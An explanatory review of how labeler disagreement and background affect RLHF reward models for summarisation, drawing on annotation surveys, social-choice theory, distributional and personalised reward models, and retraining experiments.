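In their statistical model, background and the phase of data collection together account for about 28% of the variation in ratings. Phase made the largest difference, and the last phase used different conversations from the first two, so the 28% does not measure the effect of background alone.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner estimate by measuring only the variation among people who judged the same text. No single characteristic, such as age or race, explained more than 1.7% of this variation in DICES or 2.6% in POPQUORN. The highest figure was 6.2%, in D3CODE, a dataset of judgements of offensiveness from several cultures. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

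### Why a group average says little about one labeler

We can draw only limited conclusions about an individual labeler when background explains a small share of the variation in judgements. Suppose that 60% of older labelers prefer a full account and 40% prefer the gist, and that these shares are reversed among younger labelers. When comparing a fuller summary with a shorter one, every labeler chooses the one that fits their taste 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time. Older labelers will then choose the fuller summary 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and younger labelers will choose it 44% of the time.

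If age made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand surveys of 500 older and 500 younger labelers, each making one choice. Yet age explains only 1.4% of the variation in choices. Assuming that a given older labeler wants the whole story would be wrong for 40% of them. Reading a group's average as a fact about its members in this way is called the ecological fallacy.

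A labeler's past choices predict their next one much better than their age does. An older labeler who has chosen the fuller summary in four out of five comparisons has a 79.4% chance of choosing the fuller one next time, and a younger labeler with the same record has a 78.6% chance. The gap between older and younger labelers is 12 points before those five choices are known and less than one point afterwards.

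Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found much the same with real labelers. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic, and trained a model with a separate component for each person. Adding components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve predictions. Random groups of the same sizes worked about as well as the real ones. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

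Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether background would help if characteristics were combined and the model were larger. They used five datasets, including DICES and parts of POPQUORN, and a model with 8 billion parameters. Giving the model a person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data. Giving it an arbitrary identification number for each person improved them much more, and adding the four characteristics to the number made no further difference.

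The improvement from including background came almost entirely from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. A profile such as "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree" identified one person, so the model could learn that individual's judgements rather than a pattern shared by people with that background. There was no consistent gain for people who shared a profile, and background barely helped for people who were not in the training data.

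Background may still predict judgements, despite these results. All the raters were American, and Orlikowski and colleagues point to other researchers' work in which background predicted ratings better than identity did. Age and race may also be poor proxies for whatever affects people's judgements. Fleisig and colleagues describe a study of hate speech in which race helped predict people's labels, gender and education did not, and people's use of social media and opinions about toxic content helped a great deal. For summaries, the equivalent might be how much someone reads for work, or whether they use the forum in question.

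### Small differences in a large workforce

In the example, age explains only 1.4% of the variation in choices, so it does little to predict a labeler's next choice, but hiring by age can change which kind of summary the reward model scores higher. If a team hires only the older labelers, the model's loss is lowest when the fuller summary scores 0.24 points more than the shorter one, compared with 0.24 points less if it hires only the younger ones.

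This happens because individual differences cancel out in an average, while group differences do not. Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why earlier studies of people's backgrounds reached conflicting results. They had language models predict whether people would find a text offensive, with and without a description of each person. For models prompted without further training, the description raised accuracy on individuals only from 0.587 to 0.588, even when the model first reasoned about it. But it reduced the squared error from 0.191 to 0.128 when they averaged the predictions for each text and compared them with the actual share of people who found it offensive.

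Some of that gain may have little to do with knowing about groups. Without descriptions, the models predicted for 37% of texts that fewer than one person in ten would object, when the true figure was 17%. With descriptions, the models' figure fell to 26%. A description of a person may simply lead a model to predict more disagreement, whoever that person is. Testing the models with shuffled descriptions, like the random groups of 2023, would help separate this effect from that of knowing about groups.

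### Labelers from many countries

Most of these surveys are American, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American populations. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone spoke English.

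The participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. They were much more divided over whether it should share their values (an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26). These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring a particular reply, so asking people what they value may be a poor substitute for observing their choices.

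Some characteristics predicted which topics people raised, although people of varied backgrounds raised every topic. Participants wrote their own prompts, so if people from two countries score chatbots differently, they may have different tastes or may have talked about different things. PRISM is also of little use for studying preferences about brevity, because Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to keep replies to 50 words so that length wouldn't affect the scores.

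Recruiting varied labelers isn't enough if the texts they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, argues that the usual ways of collecting comparisons cannot teach a model certain preferences, and the dataset is meant to help fix this. With summaries, the problem could arise if both candidates in every pair told the whole story. A labeler who wanted only the gist could not express that preference, whatever country they came from. The researchers see the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, and don't recommend that models satisfy every one.

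### Professional training

Experts with the same professional training can still score the same replies differently. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to practise with the rating scales and discuss discrepancies, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between replies. They disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

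In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The first asked above all whether a reply could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not seek help. The third emphasised how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances. These priorities help explain their worst disagreement, which was over whether replies were clear about the chatbot's limits. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that said outright that they came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8.

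Part of this disagreement looks like a gap in the instructions, though Jafari and colleagues call it an irreducible conflict of values. A sentence in the rating guide saying whether a referral is enough would have removed much of the disagreement about scores, but it would have overruled one of the psychiatrists. The three would also disagree less in comparisons than their scores suggest, because it doesn't matter there if one rater is stricter than another. Three people are too few to show whether their specialties, patients or personalities led them to different priorities.

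In DICES, a larger comparison between professionals and the public, Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have been applying rules the public didn't know rather than reacting differently to the same text.

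### Would the same differences appear in summaries?

Labelers' backgrounds seem to matter most when a text concerns their own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ raters judged homophobic comments more harshly than other people did, and the lynching conversation in DICES fits this pattern. By contrast, a summary that leaves out the price of a car repair does not insult or threaten anyone. Whether a labeler prefers the fuller or the shorter summary of the roommate post probably depends more on what they would use it for than on their background, and that use can change from day to day for the same person.

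Education might still affect how often labelers of summaries miss something, even if it has no effect on their tastes. Judging a summary requires careful reading, and in POPQUORN's reading comprehension task, people with a graduate degree scored 6 points out of 100 higher than people who had only finished high school. However, Pei and Jurgens scored people against existing answers, and in 8 of the 50 imperfectly scored answers they checked, the worker was right and the existing answer was wrong.

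Group differences may also reappear when the text is about certain subjects. Jørgensen and Søgaard found that white and non-white raters preferred different systems for biographies of women. Most posts in the TL;DR dataset are about relationships, and people of different ages or cultures might disagree about whether a mother-in-law's feelings are a main point or a detail.

To find out whether labelers' backgrounds predict their judgements of summaries, researchers could copy the design of DICES. They would need about a hundred labelers of known background to all compare the same few hundred pairs of summaries, with some pairs repeated to distinguish differences in preference from mistakes.

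## What theory says a single reward model does with divided judgements

A standard reward model receives no information about who made a comparison or about that person's background or tastes. It gives each summary one score, so training has to combine conflicting judgements. It does so according to an old voting rule, and the result doesn't always match the majority's preference.

### Average win rates instead of majorities

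Suppose a model writes three summaries of the roommate post. The short one gives only the dent and the question. The balanced one adds the denial and the price, and the full one also includes the photos, the friendship and the lease. Every labeler is careful and consistent, but they belong to two camps:

- 55% prefer short to balanced, and balanced to full.
- 45% prefer balanced to full, and full to short.

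| Summary | Beats short | Beats balanced | Beats full | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Full | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

If the team samples the three pairs equally often, the reward model gives the balanced summary the highest score, even though most labelers rank the short summary first and it beats each rival head to head. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when labelers differ in ways the model can't see, the standard loss ranks outputs by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.

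The proof is short. Write P(a ≻ b) for the share of labelers who choose a over b. At the minimum of the loss, changing any one score slightly makes no difference, which for equally sampled pairs means that every summary a satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the actual ones. So the model has to get each summary's average right, but not any particular pair. The ranking follows from adding ½ to both sides, for a comparison of a with itself. The left side is then the same increasing function for every summary, evaluated at that summary's own score, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score.

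Solving these equations for the example gives scores of 0.53 for balanced, 0 for short and −0.99 for full. The model then predicts that balanced beats short 63% of the time (the true rate is 45%), that short beats full 73% of the time (55%), and that balanced beats full 82% of the time (100%). All three predictions are wrong, even though the model matches each summary's average win rate. With OpenAI's low penalty, a perfectly trained policy would almost never write the short summary, which most labelers rank first.

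That may not be a bad outcome. Nobody ranks the balanced summary last, whereas 45% rank the short one last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability. It also repeats the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

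Labelers' careless mistakes distort a reward model's scores less than their differences in taste do. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden influences on labelers act like random noise with the same distribution for every output, the scores rank outputs by how much they benefit people on average. Errors from skimming might come close to meeting this condition, but a taste for brevity doesn't, because it favors short summaries over long ones.

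All of this assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each summary whatever score fits best. A real reward model uses one network for every post, so it can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, a reward model can rank two outputs in the opposite order to every labeler. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and they may be rare in large networks that learn their own features.

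### The choice of pairs can change the winner

The balanced summary scores highest because it easily beats the full one. If 90% of the comparisons were between short and balanced, and the other two pairs made up 5% each, the loss would be lowest with short scoring about 0.15 points higher than balanced. Short overtakes balanced once comparisons between the two make up more than about 69% of the total, even though no labeler's preferences have changed.

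A team might draw both summaries in each pair at random from the model's output instead of choosing pairs directly. If short and balanced summaries are equally common, the short kind scores highest when fewer than 10% of the candidates are full. This happens with nine short summaries, nine balanced ones and one full one. Adding two rewordings of the full summary makes the balanced kind score highest instead. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, but someone must still define which outputs count as close.

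*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce people's choices exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs the team samples. Decisions that seem unrelated to disagreement can therefore affect how the reward model resolves it. For example, a length limit keeps the longest summaries out of the comparisons, which removes the easy wins that put the balanced summary ahead.

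### Labeling each pair by majority vote

Now suppose the team collects many judgements of each pair and keeps only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Short beats both balanced and full, and balanced beats full, so short has two wins, balanced has one and full has none.

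The same judgements thus put the balanced summary first if the team keeps individual labels, but the short one first if it takes majority votes. Taking majority votes also removes from the training data the fact that nearly half of the labelers rank the short summary last. Experiments that retrain models on both kinds of label could show how much this matters in practice.

Training on individual labels can give a worse result than training on majority labels, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. One option is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. A second is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 point to the rest, and a third is worth 2 points to everyone. The first option beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, and its average value is 6 points, against 2.8 for the next best. But the second option has a higher average win rate, 65%, so a reward model trained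 on individual labels ranks it first, while one trained on majority labels ranks the first option highest.

Picking one winner can also discard outputs that people would have been happy with. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark chatbot replies to local questions as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three replies and was judged by three people. For 79% of the prompts, at least two people accepted more than one reply. Chua and colleagues read this as evidence of several valid cultural viewpoints, but participants accepted about 65% of all replies, and random acceptance at that rate would have given the same result for about 80% of prompts. The study still shows that asking "is this acceptable?" can reveal ties that a forced choice hides, which could be useful for summaries.

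### How strongly people feel

Comparisons record which summary a labeler prefers, but not by how much. The two invented populations below have the same two camps as before. The numbers are the value of each summary to a reader, from 0 to 1.

| | Short | Balanced | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1: the 55% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Population 1: the 45% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Population 1: average | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
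| Population 2: the 55% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Population 2: the 45% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Population 2: average | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Both populations make the same choices, but the balanced summary is much better for the first and the short one for the second. No method that uses only these choices could pick the better summary for both, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot leave out information that a minority badly needs.

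Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how costly this ignorance can be. They define distortion as the best average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. Each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model of their own, and a number η sets how reliably they pick the option they value more. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

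$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

With η at 5, someone who values one summary at 1 and another at 0 will pick the first 99% of the time. The formula then gives a minimum distortion of about 2.5, so even the best method might achieve only 40% of the possible value. For large η, RLHF's distortion can be at least about twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially with η when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. If the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently, no level of labeler reliability limits RLHF's distortion. These figures are for the worst possible population, so they don't predict how well a summariser will serve its actual readers.

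Nash learning does reach the minimum. It trains a policy, without using scores, to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example with two camps, the policy would always write the short summary, because that summary beats both rivals, even though 45% of readers like it least. When every option loses to some other option, the policy chooses among several at random. Nash learning has the best guarantee for the average reader, but that guarantee doesn't protect minorities.

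Halpern and colleagues note that with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing tastes. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. OpenAI's contractors made roughly 800 comparisons each in 2020, so a dataset that recorded who made each choice would have contained far more information than a pooled reward model can use.

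Labelers can also manipulate the Borda count. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer the full summary to the balanced one, the balanced summary's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and their favourite would win with 55%. Paid labelers have little reason to do this, especially when the team checks their answers, but users who rate the summaries in a product they rely on might do it.

### Scores with a spread

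A reward model can report how much opinions of a summary vary, along with how good the summary is on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each summary, and predicts choices with

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. This model can fit the two camps almost perfectly. It gives the short summary a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 1, the balanced one a mean of 0, and the full one a mean just below that, with almost no spread for either. Short then beats each of them about 55% of the time, and balanced nearly always beats full. A designer who ranks summaries by their means will choose the short one, and a designer who wants to avoid bad reactions can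 rank them by their tenth percentile and choose the balanced one. The model doesn't make this decision, but it does make it visible.

The method has worked on chatbot data. Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed comparisons that rewarded helpful replies with others that rewarded harmless ones, without marking which was which. The text of the replies accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 77% to 89% when the data followed only one of these standards, a sign that the labels in the mixture conflicted. The researchers also tested the models on prompts written to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A version that estimated probabilities for ten score levels, and judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

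Comparisons alone might show that opinions vary more about one summary than another, but they can't show how much opinions vary in absolute terms. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

Their solution is to ask whether each output passes two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who think it passes the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals those shares. Then

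$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

If the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, a summary that 84% of labelers call acceptable and 16% call good has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. A summary that 60% call acceptable and 40% call good has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2. Labelers would split evenly when comparing the two, and only their answers to the threshold questions show that most labelers find the first summary mediocre but disagree widely about the second.

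In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took these threshold labels from existing scores and from other models. They report better results than standard reward models on four datasets with divided opinions. A single machine-generated score per output can help set the scale, but it can't show how much people differ, so a team that cares about disagreement should ask its labelers the threshold questions.

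*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that estimates a probability for every rating on a scale, and trains it partly on outputs marked good, normal or bad. Its distributions can have two peaks, one for people who would give a summary a 9 and another for those who would give it a 2, which a single mean and standard deviation can't represent. The paper treats a wide distribution as a sign of both disagreement and the model's uncertainty. A developer would want to know which, since more data should reduce the model's uncertainty but won't make readers agree.

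### Scores for each labeler

A distribution shows that labelers disagree about a summary, but not who holds which view. For that, the training data must identify who made each comparison. The simplest approach fits a separate reward function, rᵢ, to each labeler i's choices with the usual loss. The designer can then decide whose predicted judgements count.

Gordon and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022, called jury learning, for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes jury learning as a method that models every labeler in the dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups decide the outcome, and in what proportions. For the roommate post, a jury of twelve that mirrors the labelers would have about seven members who want the short summary and five who want the balanced one, so the majority would choose the short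 one. A developer who thinks the labelers were unusually impatient could instead seat five who want the short summary and seven who want the balanced one, which would reverse the result. The choice matters as much as before, but outsiders can see it and object to it.

Few labelers judge enough summaries to train a good model from their choices alone. A more economical method learns a small number of shared components and gives each labeler a personal set of weights:

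$$r_i(\text{summary}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, v_k(\text{summary})$$

If the two components are coverage and brevity, Summary A might score 2 on coverage and 0.5 on brevity, and Summary B the reverse. A labeler who weights them 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.7 points and B 0.8, while one who weights them 0.3 and 0.7 gives A 0.95 and B 1.55. In practice, training finds the components and the weights together, and the components may not match any quality that has a name. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights once the components were fixed.

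Freedman then combines these personal models into a jury. The language model writes several candidates, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. If the jury mirrored the two camps, the winner would again depend on the rule. The balanced summary would win under the Borda count, and the short one would win under the Copeland rule, instant-runoff voting or a simple count of first choices. Freedman has tested the method only on simulated people.

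A product that can identify its reader doesn't need a vote. It could collect a few comparisons from that reader, estimate their weights and tailor its writing to their taste. Halpern and colleagues relay the concern that this can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. For summaries, a sensible limit might be to personalise length and detail but not which side of a dispute the summary reports.

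### Training for the worst-off group

The methods so far leave open whether small groups should get special protection. MaxMin training, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives priority to whichever group the policy serves worst. With a reward model r_g for each group g, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{summary} \sim \pi}\big[r_g(\text{summary})\big]$$

usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose each camp gives its favourite summary 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. The balanced summary gives the 55% one point and the 45% two. A policy can do slightly better for the worse-off camp by writing the short summary a third of the time and the balanced one the rest, which gives both camps an average of 1.33. Under this goal the sizes of the camps make no difference, so a camp of 5% would have the same influence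 as one of 45%.

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change its predictions, so the data can't be used to establish that 1 point for one group equals 1 point for another. If the first camp's scores were all two points higher, the second camp would always be worst off, and the policy would write only the balanced summary. Someone has to choose a common scale for the groups, and that choice affects which group gets priority.

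A related approach compares groups by how badly the model predicts their choices, which avoids the arbitrary constant. But a group of careless labelers is hard to predict with any model, so the method could favour that group over one with unusual tastes.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, aim to serve every group well. Their policy is given the user's groups, which may overlap. They prove that, even with one comparison per person, it eventually matches for each group the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

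The policy needs a user's groups as input both during training and in use. Brodkey and colleagues also show that if group membership is unrelated to taste, the worst-case guarantee is no better than without groups. Since background explained so little in the surveys of offensive language, sorting readers of summaries by age or race would probably achieve little. Sorting them by what they use summaries for might work better.

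| Approach | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Score with a spread | Comparisons that keep disagreement, plus threshold judgements to fix the scale |
| A model for each labeler, or a jury | Labeler-level data, with many comparisons per person |
| Shared components, personal weights | Labeler-level data to learn the components, then a few comparisons from each new person |
| MaxMin training | Group membership (or a way to infer it), comparisons from each group, and a common scale |
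| A guarantee for every group | Group membership of labelers and of users |

### Whose judgement the labels stand for

According to Freedman's summary, Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that pooling different people's feedback into one reward model is a problem of social choice, the field that studies how groups reach decisions. The example of the two camps supports this, because keeping every label gives a different winner from taking majority votes. A team that combines labels is therefore using a voting rule, even if it has never thought about voting rules.

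Voting theory can't determine which rule to use, though, because, as Freedman notes, impossibility results show that no rule has every desirable property. The comparison with elections is also loose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's point that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endlessly many texts, and what it writes changes during training. The voters are also whoever the team hired, and even a perfectly fair vote among 80 contractors wouldn't show whether contractors should decide how to summarise other people's posts.

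Coyne addresses that last problem by asking why a developer should defer to labelers at all, and finds three possible answers. Labelers may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a wider community prefers. Or they may have authority because they represent the people the system will affect.

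| Role of the labelers | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers or among labelers | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among labelers | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | Keep the shares on each side |
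| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | By a rule that needs a moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne classifies OpenAI's early summarisation projects as extension. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they wanted summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and they trained and dismissed labelers accordingly. Extension fits the prescriptive instructions that Röttger and colleagues describe, while evidence about preferences fits the descriptive ones. Outvoting the camp of 45% could therefore be right if the goal is extension, but would be wasteful if the goal is evidence about preferences.

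A team can't consistently treat labelers as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that a company might do this and still describe the result as the public's judgement, which would shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto people who never controlled it. The authority model also requires the developer to agree in advance to be bound by what the labelers decide, which most projects don't do.

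Coyne advises splitting the task and choosing a role for each part. For summaries, accuracy is a matter of fact, so a team could hire careful readers, check their agreement and take a majority vote. Choosing a role for length and detail is harder. Coyne leaves questions of style mainly to the designers, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product writes and outsiders have little moral claim to decide. That seems fair for tone, but how much detail a summary needs depends on what its readers will do with it, and they know more about that than the designers do. This is a reason to hire people like those readers and keep the share of votes for each side.

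After the task is split, someone still has to weigh accuracy against coverage. Coyne acknowledges this and says the designers face the same choice again: they can set the relative weight themselves, look for evidence about it, or give someone else the authority to decide.

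## Experiments that change the labels and retrain the model

The theory assumes unlimited data and scores that fit perfectly, so it can't show how much any of this matters in practice. Researchers can measure this by training the same model on different labels and comparing the results, but few have done so with summaries.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor took the comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020 and kept those that more than one labeler had judged. From these they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced mix of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

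Agreement among the 22 labelers varied by pair, from an even split to unanimity. One post came from someone planning a road trip across the United States. Both summaries included the question of whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and one also included a request for the best route. Each got 11 votes. Another post came from someone dating a married man who still lived with his wife. One summary explained this and said that no friends supported the relationship, while the other had a confusing sentence about what friends see. All 22 labelers chose the clear one.

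The even split is hard to reconcile with the simple model of error, in which every labeler is right 83% of the time on every item. Under that model, the probability of 11 votes each way is

$$\binom{22}{11} \times 0.83^{11} \times 0.17^{11} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 3 in 10,000. Gooding and Mansoor chose the example for its even split, so it isn't a random draw. But even if OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons had all gone to pairs with 22 votes, there would be fewer than 3,000 such pairs, and the model would predict less than one even split among them. In reality most pairs got a single vote. Some pairs must therefore be much harder than others.

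The split still doesn't show that the labelers belonged to two camps. If the two summaries were equally good and everyone guessed, an 11–11 vote would occur 17% of the time. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyses the OpenAI data with a model that allows for this. The probability that labeler w chooses summary a, shown first, over summary b is

$$\sigma\big(e^{\omega_w}\, k\,(u_a - u_b) + c\big)$$

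where u is a summary's quality, ω is higher for more consistent labelers, k depends on how closely related the sources of the two summaries are, and c allows for a preference for whichever summary comes first. An even split then needs only two summaries of similar quality. However, each summary has one quality that applies to every labeler, so this model would also treat two firmly opposed camps of 11 as a tie.

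Almost anyone can see that a garbled summary is worse than a clear one, so a reward model trained only on such pairs may learn to spot obvious faults and little else. Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating easy pairs automatically and having people label the hard ones.

The reward model trained on mixed agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The test somewhat favours the mixed and random sets, because its comparisons were also a random sample and so had a similar range of difficulty. The low-agreement labels may still contain useful information, since a model that was also given each labeler's identity might have learned more from them.

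Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with the expert scores in SummEval, the set of rated news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. ROUGE-1 is an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
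|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-1 (no training) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, the two qualities on which SummEval's experts differed most, while the high-agreement set did best on factual consistency. This makes sense if people agree more easily about factual errors than about what belongs in a summary.

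But the random sample casts doubt on the pattern. Gooding and Mansoor note that its spread of agreement was close to that of the mixed set, yet the correlation with factual consistency was 0.69 for the model trained on the random sample and 0.35 for the one trained on the mixed set. Since similar training sets can differ by 0.34, the gap of 0.40 between high and mixed agreement may have little to do with agreement. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation was 0.63 for the random sample, 0.57 for both the high-agreement and mixed sets, and 0.13 for the low-agreement set. Only the low-agreement set differs from the others by a large and consistent enough margin to rely on.

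To see whether the reward models also led to better summaries, Gooding and Mansoor used each one to train T5-small, a very small language model. The mixed set gave the highest ROUGE scores and the low-agreement set the lowest. This is weak evidence, because nobody read the new summaries to judge which were better. ROUGE rewards a summary for sharing words with the Reddit author's own, which OpenAI's labelers had usually liked less than the model's. In the table, ROUGE-1 also matches the experts less well on coherence than do three of the four reward models it is used to evaluate.

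These results give a team reason to avoid training only on pairs that split its labelers evenly, but little reason to prefer a carefully balanced set to a random one. This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding that removing low-confidence choices didn't help.

### Feedback from different groups of people

Gooding and Mansoor compared sets that differed in their summaries, but not in who had judged them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the labelers matter by training models on different social groups' feedback on chatbot replies. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with summaries.

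The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. The replies came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

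Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in the share of replies are smaller. If women called half of the replies toxic, men would call about 45% of them toxic. If white participants called half of the replies emotionally aware, Black participants would say the same of about 59%. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and people aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than the youngest group of giving a higher rating for helpfulness.

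The researchers estimated 70 such effects and found seven significant. Three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, but most of the seven passed much stricter ones, so the groups probably do differ. Unlike the surveys of offensive language, these figures don't show what share of the variation is explained by background.

#### What the group-trained models did

For each contrast, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and trained seven existing models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the trained models' replies.

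| Trained on feedback from | Compared with | Quality scored | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

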